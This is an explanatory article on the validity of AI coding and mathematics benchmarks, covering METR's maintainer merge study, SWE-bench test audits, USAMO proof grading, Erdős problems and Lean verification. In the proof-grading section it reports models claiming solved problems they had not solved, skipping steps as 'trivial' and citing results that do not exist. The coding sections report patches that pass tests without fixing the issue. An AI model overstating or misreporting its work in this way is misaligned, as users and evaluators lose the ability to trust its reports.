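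The reasons for rejection varied between models, which a single acceptance rate doesn't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests without fixing the issue. The acceptance rate hardly changed with Claude Opus 4, but many more of its patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. That is progress, but an accept-or-reject score doesn't measure it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 did much worse on quality than the Anthropic models, although it passed the tests about as often as the best of them.

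The study measures how often a model's first draft was good enough, and METR doesn't conclude from it that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback. The human fixes in the study were final versions, and human contributors usually revise their changes after a maintainer comments on them. A model that had seen the comment "this duplicates an existing function" might have quickly removed the duplicate.

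### Testing the human baseline correction

The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human fixes, or about 68 per cent. Because the projects had merged all 47 years before, METR treats the rejections as noise in the maintainers' decisions. It divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted gets a corrected score of 50 per cent.

Some correction is justified, because without one, AI patches of the same quality as the human fixes would appear to fall short by 32 points. The maintainers rated the human fixes as 90 per cent of the way to mergeable on average, and rated about 85 per cent of them at 80 per cent or higher, so many of the rejections must have been close calls.

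But dividing by 0.68 allows for only one kind of mistake. It assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good work and never accept bad work. Suppose that they accept 68 per cent of good patches and a share *q* of bad ones, and that a share *t* of the model's patches are good. Then

observed rate = 0.68 × *t* + *q* × (1 − *t*)

and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (observed rate − *q*) / (0.68 − *q*)

If *q* is zero, the formula is the same as METR's correction. If *q* is above zero, some of the accepted patches are bad, and the true share of good patches is lower than METR's figure. The table applies the formula to METR's illustrative 34 per cent and to the 39.5 per cent of passing patches that the maintainers accepted in the study.

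| Share of bad patches accepted (*q*) | True rate if 34% are accepted | True rate if 39.5% are accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 58% |
| 0.05 | 46% | 55% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 51% |
| 0.20 | 29% | 41% |

The last column is more relevant to this study because patches that failed the tests automatically counted as rejections, so a lenient maintainer could not accept them.

Nobody knows the true value of *q*, because METR didn't include plausible-looking patches that it knew to be bad. The closest substitute is the 31 patches that failed their tests. The maintainers approved very few of them, which suggests that *q* is around 0.04. However, a patch that fails its tests probably has a more obvious fault than a bad patch that passes, and the maintainers had no tests to run. For bad patches that pass, a value of 0.1 is quite possible and would lower the share of good ones to almost exactly half.

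The baseline of 68 per cent is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human fixes. The true figure could be anywhere from about 54 to 80 per cent, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the corrected average gap runs from about 15 to 29 percentage points. The gap would disappear only if the maintainers accepted about 39.5 per cent of good work, which is well below the range.

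The baseline could also be distorted if maintainers recognised some of the human fixes. If some approved a fix because they remembered it, maintainers would approve less than 68 per cent of equally good work they didn't recognise, and METR's correction is too small. A larger correction would raise the AI patches' adjusted acceptance rate, while accounting for bad patches that maintainers accepted would lower it. Neither change seems large enough to overturn the finding that the pass rate was well above the acceptance rate.

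### Are merge rates improving?

The trend is much less certain. METR fitted a straight line to each score against the models' release dates, from mid-2024 to September 2025. The corrected acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate. The standard error is 5.5, so the 95 per cent interval is roughly −1 to 20 points. The estimate also changes considerably depending on which data are used.

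| Patches included | Average gap (points) | Difference in yearly gain (points) | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, corrected | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All, uncorrected | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Leading models only, corrected | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn, corrected | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx, corrected | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest, corrected | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

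A positive difference means the pass rate rose faster. In scikit-learn the acceptance rate rose faster, but the error is large enough that the true difference could be zero. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so their larger figures may reflect one person's standards as much as the project's.

The "leading models" row excludes GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it came out. The averages with and without it imply that GPT-5's gap is nearly 39 points, almost double the average for the Claude models. Because GPT-5 is also one of the two newest models in the sample and the only one from OpenAI, a difference between the two companies' models can look like a change over time. METR's standard errors don't account for this because they treat the choice of models as fixed.

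The rising pass rate is enough to explain even the full 9.6-point difference, so that difference would not show that newer models' passing code was less acceptable. The corrected and uncorrected figures together imply that the pass rate rose by about 28 points a year and the corrected acceptance rate by about 18. If maintainers had accepted the same 58 per cent of passing patches from every model, the acceptance rate would have risen by about 16 points a year. That is 12 points fewer than the pass rate, a slightly larger difference than the one measured.

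*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, gives a more pessimistic reading, arguing that acceptance rates had not risen since early 2025. It compares three descriptions of METR's five acceptance rates: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and a constant rate. Each description was fitted to four of the models and used to predict the fifth, with each model left out in turn. The average squared error was lowest for the constant rate (0.0100), followed by the step (0.0117) and the line (0.0129). The post concludes that language models had not become better at programming for over a year.

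The numbers don't support that conclusion. Their square roots give typical errors of about 11.4, 10.8 and 10 percentage points, so the three descriptions did about equally badly, on five predictions each. The test also puts a sloping line at a disadvantage. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the missing model, the line has to extend back eight months from four models that came out within about seven months of each other, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction, a problem a flat line doesn't have. The best-scoring description, no change at any time, also contradicts the step up in late 2024 that the author saw in the chart.

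On Hacker News, croemer objected to fitting a straight line to a percentage, since a line eventually passes 100. He or she preferred a logistic curve, which levels off. Another commenter, kqr, replied that the line and the curve were practically the same over so narrow a range and did equally well in the leave-one-out test. That seems right, but the main difficulty is having only five models, which no choice of curve can make up for.

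The data don't show whether acceptance was flat or rising during 2025, because leaving out a single model can change the result. Leaving out GPT-5 would strengthen the case for improvement, while leaving out Claude 3.5 Sonnet would strengthen the case for a plateau. Entropic Thoughts concedes that newer models may have brought a clear improvement, and that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully.

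### Models released in 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of METR's blinded review with models from 2026. The newest model in that March study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. Scores that include code quality have risen since then. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* cites Anthropic's reported scores on the hardest part of FrontierCode, which are 29.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 13.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. However, these scores are not maintainers' decisions on whether to merge the code.

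The closest evidence on real merges comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026). On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed the public pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension, and compared them with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Any change that affected everybody on the same day would show up in both groups and cancel out.

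Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 points (95 per cent interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also found that the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) among 1,208 developers who moved to a newer Claude model at one of five other releases in 2026. Across those five releases and the suspension, the benchmark gains ranged from 5 to 18 points.

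These merges measure something different from METR's reviews. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the author of the change made 95 per cent of the merges, and 90 per cent had no approval from anyone else. The typical pull request was merged less than half an hour after it was opened. A merge here mostly means that the developer who had asked for the code was satisfied with it, perhaps after several rounds of correction that were not publicly recorded. In METR's study, a maintainer judged a stranger's first attempt.

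The merge rate also had very little room to improve. In the week before they switched models, developers already had 94.5 per cent of their pull requests merged within seven days, and most had every one merged. Hua therefore checked measures that could rise further. The share merged within an hour started at around 75 per cent and didn't rise. The merge rate among developers who had at least one unmerged pull request didn't rise either, though that estimate has an interval of more than five points either side. The number of merged pull requests per week rose by 2.4 per cent, with an interval from −4.9 to +10.2 per cent.

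METR's results imply only a small effect. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 6.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. If maintainers accepted 58 per cent of the additional passes, as they did in the March study after correction, Fable 5 would produce fewer than four more acceptable patches per hundred. Hua's estimate for pull requests that actually used Fable 5 is 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0, which is consistent with both a gain of that size and no effect.

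Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. Pull request descriptions did not get longer after an upgrade, and the share of pull requests that added new features stayed the same, so developers don't seem to have given the better model harder tasks. If so, even a large improvement in the quality of difficult changes would barely affect these merge rates, but a blinded review of the same difficult issues could detect it.

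## Audits of the tests: wrong passes and wrong failures

METR's maintainers rejected some patches that had passed the tests, but better tests could have caught only the ones with bugs. Several groups have audited the tests to find out how common such bugs are. Most checked passing patches for wrong passes, while OpenAI mainly examined tasks that models had failed, which mostly turns up wrong failures. Neither approach gives a benchmark's full error rate.

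### Finding wrong passes

The charting library seaborn has a function, PolyFit, that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. One SWE-bench task is to make it handle missing values, and the benchmark's test uses only data with gaps in both x and y. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists differ in length. The patch passes the test, but if only x has a gap, the function stops with an error, so it doesn't do what the task asked. If x and y have gaps in different rows, the two lists can be the same length but pair the wrong values, and the length check doesn't catch this.

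In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found wrong passes by having GPT-4o write more tests and running them on both the human fix and the agents' patches. Where the results differed, two of the researchers worked out why. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests, and 92 wrong passes on those tasks. Another 79 wrong passes occurred because the program that reads the test log misread the names of tests whose entries ran over two lines. Correcting both problems changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard.

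Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three agents. They first ran all of each project's tests, including those that SWE-bench leaves out. About 7.8 per cent of the patches failed a test that the human fix passed, so the benchmark could have caught them by running the projects' existing tests.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests that give different results for a patch and the human fix. The model succeeded for 29.6 per cent of the patches, but a patch can differ from the human fix and still be right. They inspected 77 of these patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the relevant behaviour. One of the 51 let users save and reload a chart, but the reloaded chart lost its link to an internal object that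 the human fix kept available.

From this sample they estimated that 11 per cent of all passing patches were wrong and that these had raised the agents' scores by about six points. If the undecided patches were all wrong too, the share would be about 31 per cent. An earlier manual check, *SWE-Bench+* (2024), classed 12.5 per cent of one GPT-4 agent's passing patches on SWE-bench Verified as incorrect and another 9.8 per cent as incomplete, a combined share between those two figures.

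### Attacking the tests with faulty patches

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched for gaps more aggressively, by writing faulty patches on purpose and checking whether the tests caught them. One of their cases comes from the astronomy library astropy, which reads a file format that marks missing values with the word "NO". A user had complained that astropy accepted the format's commands only in capitals, and the human fix makes it ignore case throughout. The method has five steps:

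1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the human fix and the existing tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on incidental details of the human fix, such as the exact wording of an error message.
2. A program finds lines of code related to the fix that the tests never run, and GPT-5 writes tests for them.
3. GPT-5 writes altered versions of the human fix that are wrong but pass the original tests. One altered version of the astropy fix recognises "NO" and "no" but not "No".
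4. Three model verdicts decide, by majority, whether each altered version really behaves differently. If it does and still passes, GPT-5 writes a test that catches it, such as a file containing "No". If it behaves the same as the human fix but fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.
5. The researchers run old submissions against the new tests.

They rescored 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8 per cent), including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average. The first batch of tests, produced by simply asking GPT-5 for more, lowered scores by 10.3 points. The tests for unused lines brought the fall to 11.3 points, and the faulty versions accounted for the rest.

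All 30 agents changed rank when rescored. The leader, TRAE running ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent and from first place to fifth. Only 8.4 points had originally separated first place from thirtieth, so small differences in how much the scores changed could alter the order. The researchers also rescored 29 models that had all used the same simple agent, with original scores from 8 to 74.4 per cent. Seventeen kept their rank and none moved more than three places. Weak tests can therefore change which model or agent comes first when scores are close, but they had not hidden large differences between models.

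Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents score much lower, the average fall was 16.5 points.

### Different from the human fix, or wrong?

Generated tests can also reject good work. *SWE-ABS* checked its new tests by hand and found over-strict ones on 53 of the 500 tasks. In one case, the human fix for the testing tool pytest happened to cut a piece of text to 42 characters, and a new test rejected anything longer, although the issue set no limit. *SWE-ABS* repaired these tests before calculating its main results, but the 53 tasks still account for 23 per cent of the rejections, more than twice their share of the benchmark. Leaving out these tasks lowers the rejection rate to 15.2 per cent and the average fall to 11.2 points.

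Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One task was to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The new tests rejected 25 patches that fail when the password is a number instead of text, but handling numeric passwords may not have been part of the task. The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, and found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. They had no named category for correct patches that the tests wrongly rejected.

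A small check of a similar method suggests how often this happens. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), language models identified patches that had wrongly passed the tests in a set of training tasks, and the researchers confirmed each one with a counterexample. Two of the researchers judged 15 of these patches without knowing the verdicts. One considered 10 incorrect, and the other 12.

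In *SWE-Proof* (2026), added tests overturned 26.8 per cent of patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a higher figure than in SWE-ABS. A test counted if the agent's patch failed it and the human fix passed it, so this figure is closer in meaning to the 29.6 per cent of patches that behaved differently in the study by Wang and colleagues than to the 11 per cent they estimated were wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 33 studies in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, also distinguish a difference in behaviour from a breach of the requirements. They chose not to pool rates from different sets of patches.

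| Audit of SWE-bench Verified | What counted against a passing patch | Share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | It failed one of the project's existing tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Inspection showed it was wrong (estimate from a sample) | 11.0% |
| *SWE-ABS*, without the 53 tasks | It failed a generated test | 15.2% |
| *SWE-ABS*, all tasks | It failed a generated test, after repairs to over-strict ones | 19.8% |
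| *SWE-Proof* | It failed a generated test that the human fix passed | 26.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | A generated test gave different results for it and the human fix | 29.6% |

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much of METR's gap comes from bugs. In METR's study of maintainers, about 58 per cent of patches passed the tests, and the corrected acceptance rate was 24 points lower. If a fifth of the passes were wrong and the maintainers caught them all, bugs would explain about 12 of the 24 points. With the range of 11 to 31 per cent from Wang and colleagues, bugs would explain between 6 and 18 points. The maintainers had no tests to run and probably missed some bugs, so better tests would close less of the gap than this. At least a quarter of the gap, and perhaps well over half, would remain even with better tests.

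### Names and behaviour the task never mentioned

Tests can wrongly fail a correct patch because it gives a function a different name. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix added a helper function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests import that function, although its name doesn't appear in the user's complaint. A patch that shows the type hints correctly but gives its helper another name will fail, because the import error stops the tests before they check any diagrams.

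The example comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests enforced details of the implementation, as in the pylint case. In 18.8 per cent, they checked behaviour that the task hadn't asked for. One task from the algebra library sympy describes a single issue, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

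The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that o3 didn't solve reliably. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. Faults of this kind are probably rarer among the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, but this audit didn't cover them.

A model can pass an over-strict test if it has memorised the human fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called edit_only, which wasn't explicitly specified in the task, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django 4.1 introduced that parameter. Over-strict tests therefore both lower scores and favour models that were trained on the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

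OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. OpenAI classed 200 tasks (27.4 per cent) as broken this way. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately from this process, and their review found 249 broken tasks (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the public tasks are broken.

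One of these faults, thin test coverage, can raise scores by letting incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered it the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review. *SWE-ABS* found at least one wrong pass on 97 of its 150 Pro tasks. The reviews and *SWE-ABS* aren't strictly comparable, because a gap that lets one bad patch through doesn't necessarily make a task broken. Still, people who read a test seem to miss many gaps that a deliberately faulty patch exposes.

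*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* audits whole benchmarks, not only the tasks that models fail. Two language models read each task and its tests, and the researchers flagged the task only if both models judged that a reasonable, correct fix could fail. They flagged 23 per cent of SWE-bench Verified and 35 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro. The method caught 89 per cent of the tasks that earlier human audits had found over-strict, and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of tasks known to be fine. METR's maintainers had found a wrong failure on only one issue in 27, but they were deciding whether to merge each patch, so they would not have counted the failure of a correct but clumsily coded patch as wrong.

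### Code that the tests don't need

Even tests that perfectly check what a task asks for would pass a patch that also does something else. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu looked for such additions in 7,660 passing patches by 18 models (*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, 2026). Most patches were for SWE-bench Verified and the rest for DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

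They illustrate this with an invented patch for a function, parse_date, that raises an error when it receives empty text. The patch contains the fix, a check on the input's type, a renamed variable and a line that logs debugging information. Undoing the fix makes the test fail, but undoing any of the other changes doesn't. Three of the four changes are therefore unneeded, and the patch gets the same score as the fix alone.

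Real patches had much less unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11 per cent of the code blocks in a model's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14 per cent for the human fixes. The typical model changed 2.3 times as many lines as the developers did, but most of its extra edits were tests and documentation. An agent's own tests don't count towards its benchmark score, although a maintainer might want them.

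"Unneeded" here means only that the tests passed without the block. Goel and colleagues had a language model write scripts to compare the software's behaviour with and without each block, and 89 per cent of the unneeded blocks changed that behaviour. For 35 per cent of the blocks, the human fix behaved like the agent's full patch, which suggests that the block was useful and the tests had a gap. For 45 per cent, the human fix behaved like the patch without the block, so the agent had changed behaviour that the developers had not.

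Better tests could fill the gaps, but they could reject an unrequested change only if someone had decided how the software should behave in that situation. About 11 per cent of the unneeded blocks, such as duplicate checks, made no difference in any script. Functional tests cannot detect such code, or the branch in the stdlib-js function that could never run.

A model's pass rate is a poor guide to how much surplus code it writes. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified (80.6 and 81.4 per cent), but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task, compared with 0.34 for Sonnet. Across all 18 models, pass rate had no clear relationship with surplus on that benchmark, but on DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more surplus. No human reviewers labelled the blocks, so the study doesn't show how many would have led to a rejection.

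### Whether the errors cancel

Wrong passes raise a model's score and wrong failures lower it. Surplus code usually doesn't change the score, so it can widen the gap between pass rate and acceptance rate even when the tests are correct.

Two of the audits are roughly comparable because each rescored 30 leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified, though not necessarily the same 30. Stricter tests lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points in *SWE-ABS*, while looser tests raised them by 6.6 to 12 points, depending on the submission, in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. Combined, these changes would mean the original scores were about 3 to 8 points too high. With the smaller fall of 11.2 points, the original scores could be from about 5 points too high to 1 point too low.

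Both adjustments are probably too large. Some of the patches that SWE-ABS rejected may be valid, and looser tests can let bad patches through. In the study that loosened the tests, a model was also forced to relax tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29 per cent of the failed patches then passed.

So the errors partly cancel in the average score, but not for individual patches. If both sets of corrections were right, the original tests would have wrongly passed or failed 21 to 27 of every 100 attempts, even though the pass rate was off by only 3 to 8 points. The balance of errors also varies between agents. Their scores fell by 10.6 to 18.4 points under stricter tests, a difference large enough to reverse the order of two agents with similar scores.

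## Mathematics: final answers, graded proofs and formal checking

The audits of software tests looked for inputs that would expose a wrong patch, but a patch that passed them could still be wrong. Mathematical work can be scored in three ways. A program can compare the final answer with the known one, an expert can grade the written proof, or a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The last method is stricter than the other two and than the software audits. The three methods can give conflicting scores for the same work.

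### Right answers without proofs

Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for all positive whole numbers *k* that make

(C(*n*,0)^*k* + C(*n*,1)^*k* + … + C(*n*,*n*)^*k*) / (*n* + 1)

a whole number for every positive whole number *n*, where C(*n*,*i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. Setting *n* = 2 gives (2 + 2^*k*)/3, which is a whole number only if *k* is even, so one line of arithmetic rules out every odd *k*. A few more trials suggest that every even *k* works, and "all even numbers" is indeed the answer. The hard part is proving that an even *k* works for every *n*. A program that compares final answers would give full credit to someone who had only guessed.

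Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave the six USAMO problems to eleven models and had experts grade the proofs. On Problem 5, no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but then wrote only the number 2 in the final-answer box. An answer-matching program would have marked that wrong, so this scoring can fail to credit good reasoning as well as overlook bad reasoning.

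Final-answer checking also can't be used on problems that have no final answer. Problem 1, for example, asks only for a proof that, for any fixed *k* and *d*, all the digits of *n*^*k* in base 2*n* are greater than *d* once the odd number *n* is large enough.

Each of the four graders had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for one. Each model tried each problem four times. Two graders marked every solution out of 7, with credit for partial progress, so the maximum for the contest was 42. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 came first with an average of 12.6, or 30 per cent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. The other seven models scored 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

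Petrov and colleagues describe the leading models of the same generation as matching or beating top human competitors on contests where only the answer counts, such as the AIME, a USAMO qualifying round with numerical answers. They considered the AIME nearly exhausted as a benchmark for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, but these models got 25 and 19 per cent of the points for their USAMO proofs.

The USAMO is also the harder contest, so that drop reflects both harder problems and stricter scoring, and the two sets of scores don't show how much each contributed. The graders' notes are better evidence about the scoring. Models noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held, which is often enough to get a numerical answer right. o3-mini skipped essential steps by calling them trivial, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited results that don't exist. The models claimed to have solved the problem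 in every attempt except two, in which o3 conceded that it could not give a rigorous solution to Problem 2.

The scores of the top four models are less certain than the rest. The researchers added them after the first round of grading, when the solutions were no longer fully anonymous, and all but Gemini came out after the problems were public. Even so, they earned nearly all their points on Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest.

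### Proof grades since spring 2025

Those grades were out of date within months. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of that year's six IMO problems and scored 35 out of 42, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score. Each problem is worth 7 points, so neither score included partial credit. The IMO certified Google DeepMind's score, while former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs.

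The rise from 30 to 83 per cent is only a rough measure of progress, because the contests, models and graders were all different. But the higher score came from full marks on five complete proofs, not from generous partial credit. The best models in the spring rarely solved more than two problems.

The improvement didn't reach every model at once. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (November 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, which scores short answers and full proofs separately. The paper found that leading models still struggled, and that for most of them a correct short answer did not reliably mean correct reasoning. Systems that write formal proofs were improving too. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists as a January 2026 milestone that AxiomProver had solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a contest for university students, during the competition.

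### Correct solutions to the wrong question

Contest organisers check their problems carefully, so graders rarely have to wonder what a question means, but research problems are less clearly stated. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on ErdosProblems.com. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe how they ran Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that the site marked as open in December 2025.

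| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Solutions that Aletheia's own checker considered possibly correct | 212 |
| Solutions that mathematicians could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct solutions | 63 |
| Correct solutions to the problem as Erdős meant it | 13 |
| New solutions to all or part of a problem | 4 |

The mathematicians worked in two rounds. A team mostly from other fields quickly cut the 212 solutions to 27, which specialists then examined closely. Since 63 solutions were technically correct, the first round must have set aside at least 36 of them, presumably because they obviously missed the point.

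Of the 200 solutions that got a definite mark, 31.5 per cent were valid but only 6.5 per cent answered the intended question. The other 50 valid solutions relied on readings that Erdős had not intended, which often made the problem trivial. Some of these misreadings came from the information Aletheia was given rather than from a lack of mathematical ability. It did not have the site's conventions for technical terms, some of which have more than one accepted meaning, and a few problems contained copying errors.

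Problem 75 was one of the hardest cases to catch. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to give every two joined points different colours. The problem asks whether a graph can have chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, even though every large finite part of it contains a large set of points with no lines between them. For any ε above zero, this set must include more than *n*^(1−ε) of the part's *n* points once *n* is large enough.

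Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem provides a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any finite part that needs *k* colours, for *k* of at least 3, has at least 2^(2^(*k*−3)) points. A part with *n* points therefore needs at most log₂ log₂ *n* + 3 colours. Points of the same colour are never joined, so the most common colour alone supplies at least

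*n* / (log₂ log₂ *n* + 3)

unjoined points, and this is more than *n*^(1−ε) when *n* is large.

The argument is correct and answers the problem as the website listed it. Outside experts then told the team that this was not the intended problem. Bloom's site had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős, who had misstated it there. Feng and colleagues spell out the missing condition for a stronger version of the problem, where the graph must also have only ℵ₁ points. Aletheia's argument does not limit the number of points. Lean would have accepted a formal version of the proof because it would have been checking the same misstated problem.

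Not all of the 13 solutions that answered the right question were new. Aletheia had found published solutions to five of the problems, and the mathematicians later found published solutions to another four, which Aletheia had apparently not copied. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions, but further literature searches reduced the count to four. They judged that none of the four would merit a research paper on its own.

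The experts could also disagree about whether a proof was valid. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to Problem 1051, which asks whether the sum of a certain infinite series must be irrational. Four accepted it. The fifth marked it incorrect because it justified an important step only by appealing to "standard comparison theorems", and discussion didn't settle the matter. The team published a solution from another run instead. One of its members, Kevin Barreto, has since written that solution in Lean, which checks every step of a proof by computer.

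### Formal checking as a complete test

A Lean file contains a theorem and its proof, both written as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic logical rules (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). A proof covers every case the theorem applies to, whereas unit tests cover only the inputs someone chose.

The Riemann hypothesis is a good example of the difference. It is the conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Checking zeros one at a time is a kind of unit test, and no number of successful checks could prove the hypothesis, as Menow's *Claude face à Riemann* points out.

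On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof as correct in a joint announcement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

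No expert could have graded that much text, but HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one independently written checker, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three. Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Con-leche also comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof.

When a judge asks only whether a Lean file proves the theorem written in it, formal checking very nearly always agrees with the judge. The exceptions are faults in the checking itself. For example, five of the 175,187 files at first hit a limit on computing steps in the checker lean4lean, and they passed when Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, raised the limit.

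A file can also run without errors and still leave something unproved. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes two ways this can happen. The file can include an extra axiom, which Lean treats as true without proof, or the command "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a missing step for now. Lean can list everything a theorem relies on, so both are easy to detect. Sutherland found that Alpöge's main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

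Formal checking is much less complete as a test of proofs written in ordinary language. Petrov and colleagues object that formal checking can reject an otherwise valid proof over a small slip for which an expert might deduct a point. Feng and colleagues note that only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, so a model that has to write formal proofs can't cite most known results. Alpöge's proof depends directly only on Mathlib, so the proof's 17 million lines have to include everything else it needs.

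### Whether the theorem is the right one

The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem's formal statement matches its title. If someone wrote an easier statement and called it the Riemann hypothesis, a proof of it would pass every check described so far. A person has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, although that is far less work than reading the proof.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the comparison was unusually secure. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib, more than a year before there was a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib. Sutherland also tested whether he could use the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis,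 which could expose a formal statement that was subtly too weak.

An obscure problem has no such history. The statement of Problem 75 came from a single faulty sentence by the person who posed it, and the error went unnoticed until outside experts caught it. A formal proof is therefore most convincing when many mathematicians already agree on how to state the question. For a new or little-known conjecture, someone still has to judge whether the program checked the intended statement, and the Erdős study suggests that this can take longer than checking the proof.

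### Whether anyone understands the proof

Soon after the release, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet (ENTER.CO, *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*). That included Alpöge, who had steered the work but admitted presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. Alpöge hopes to simplify the proof and write it up for human readers.

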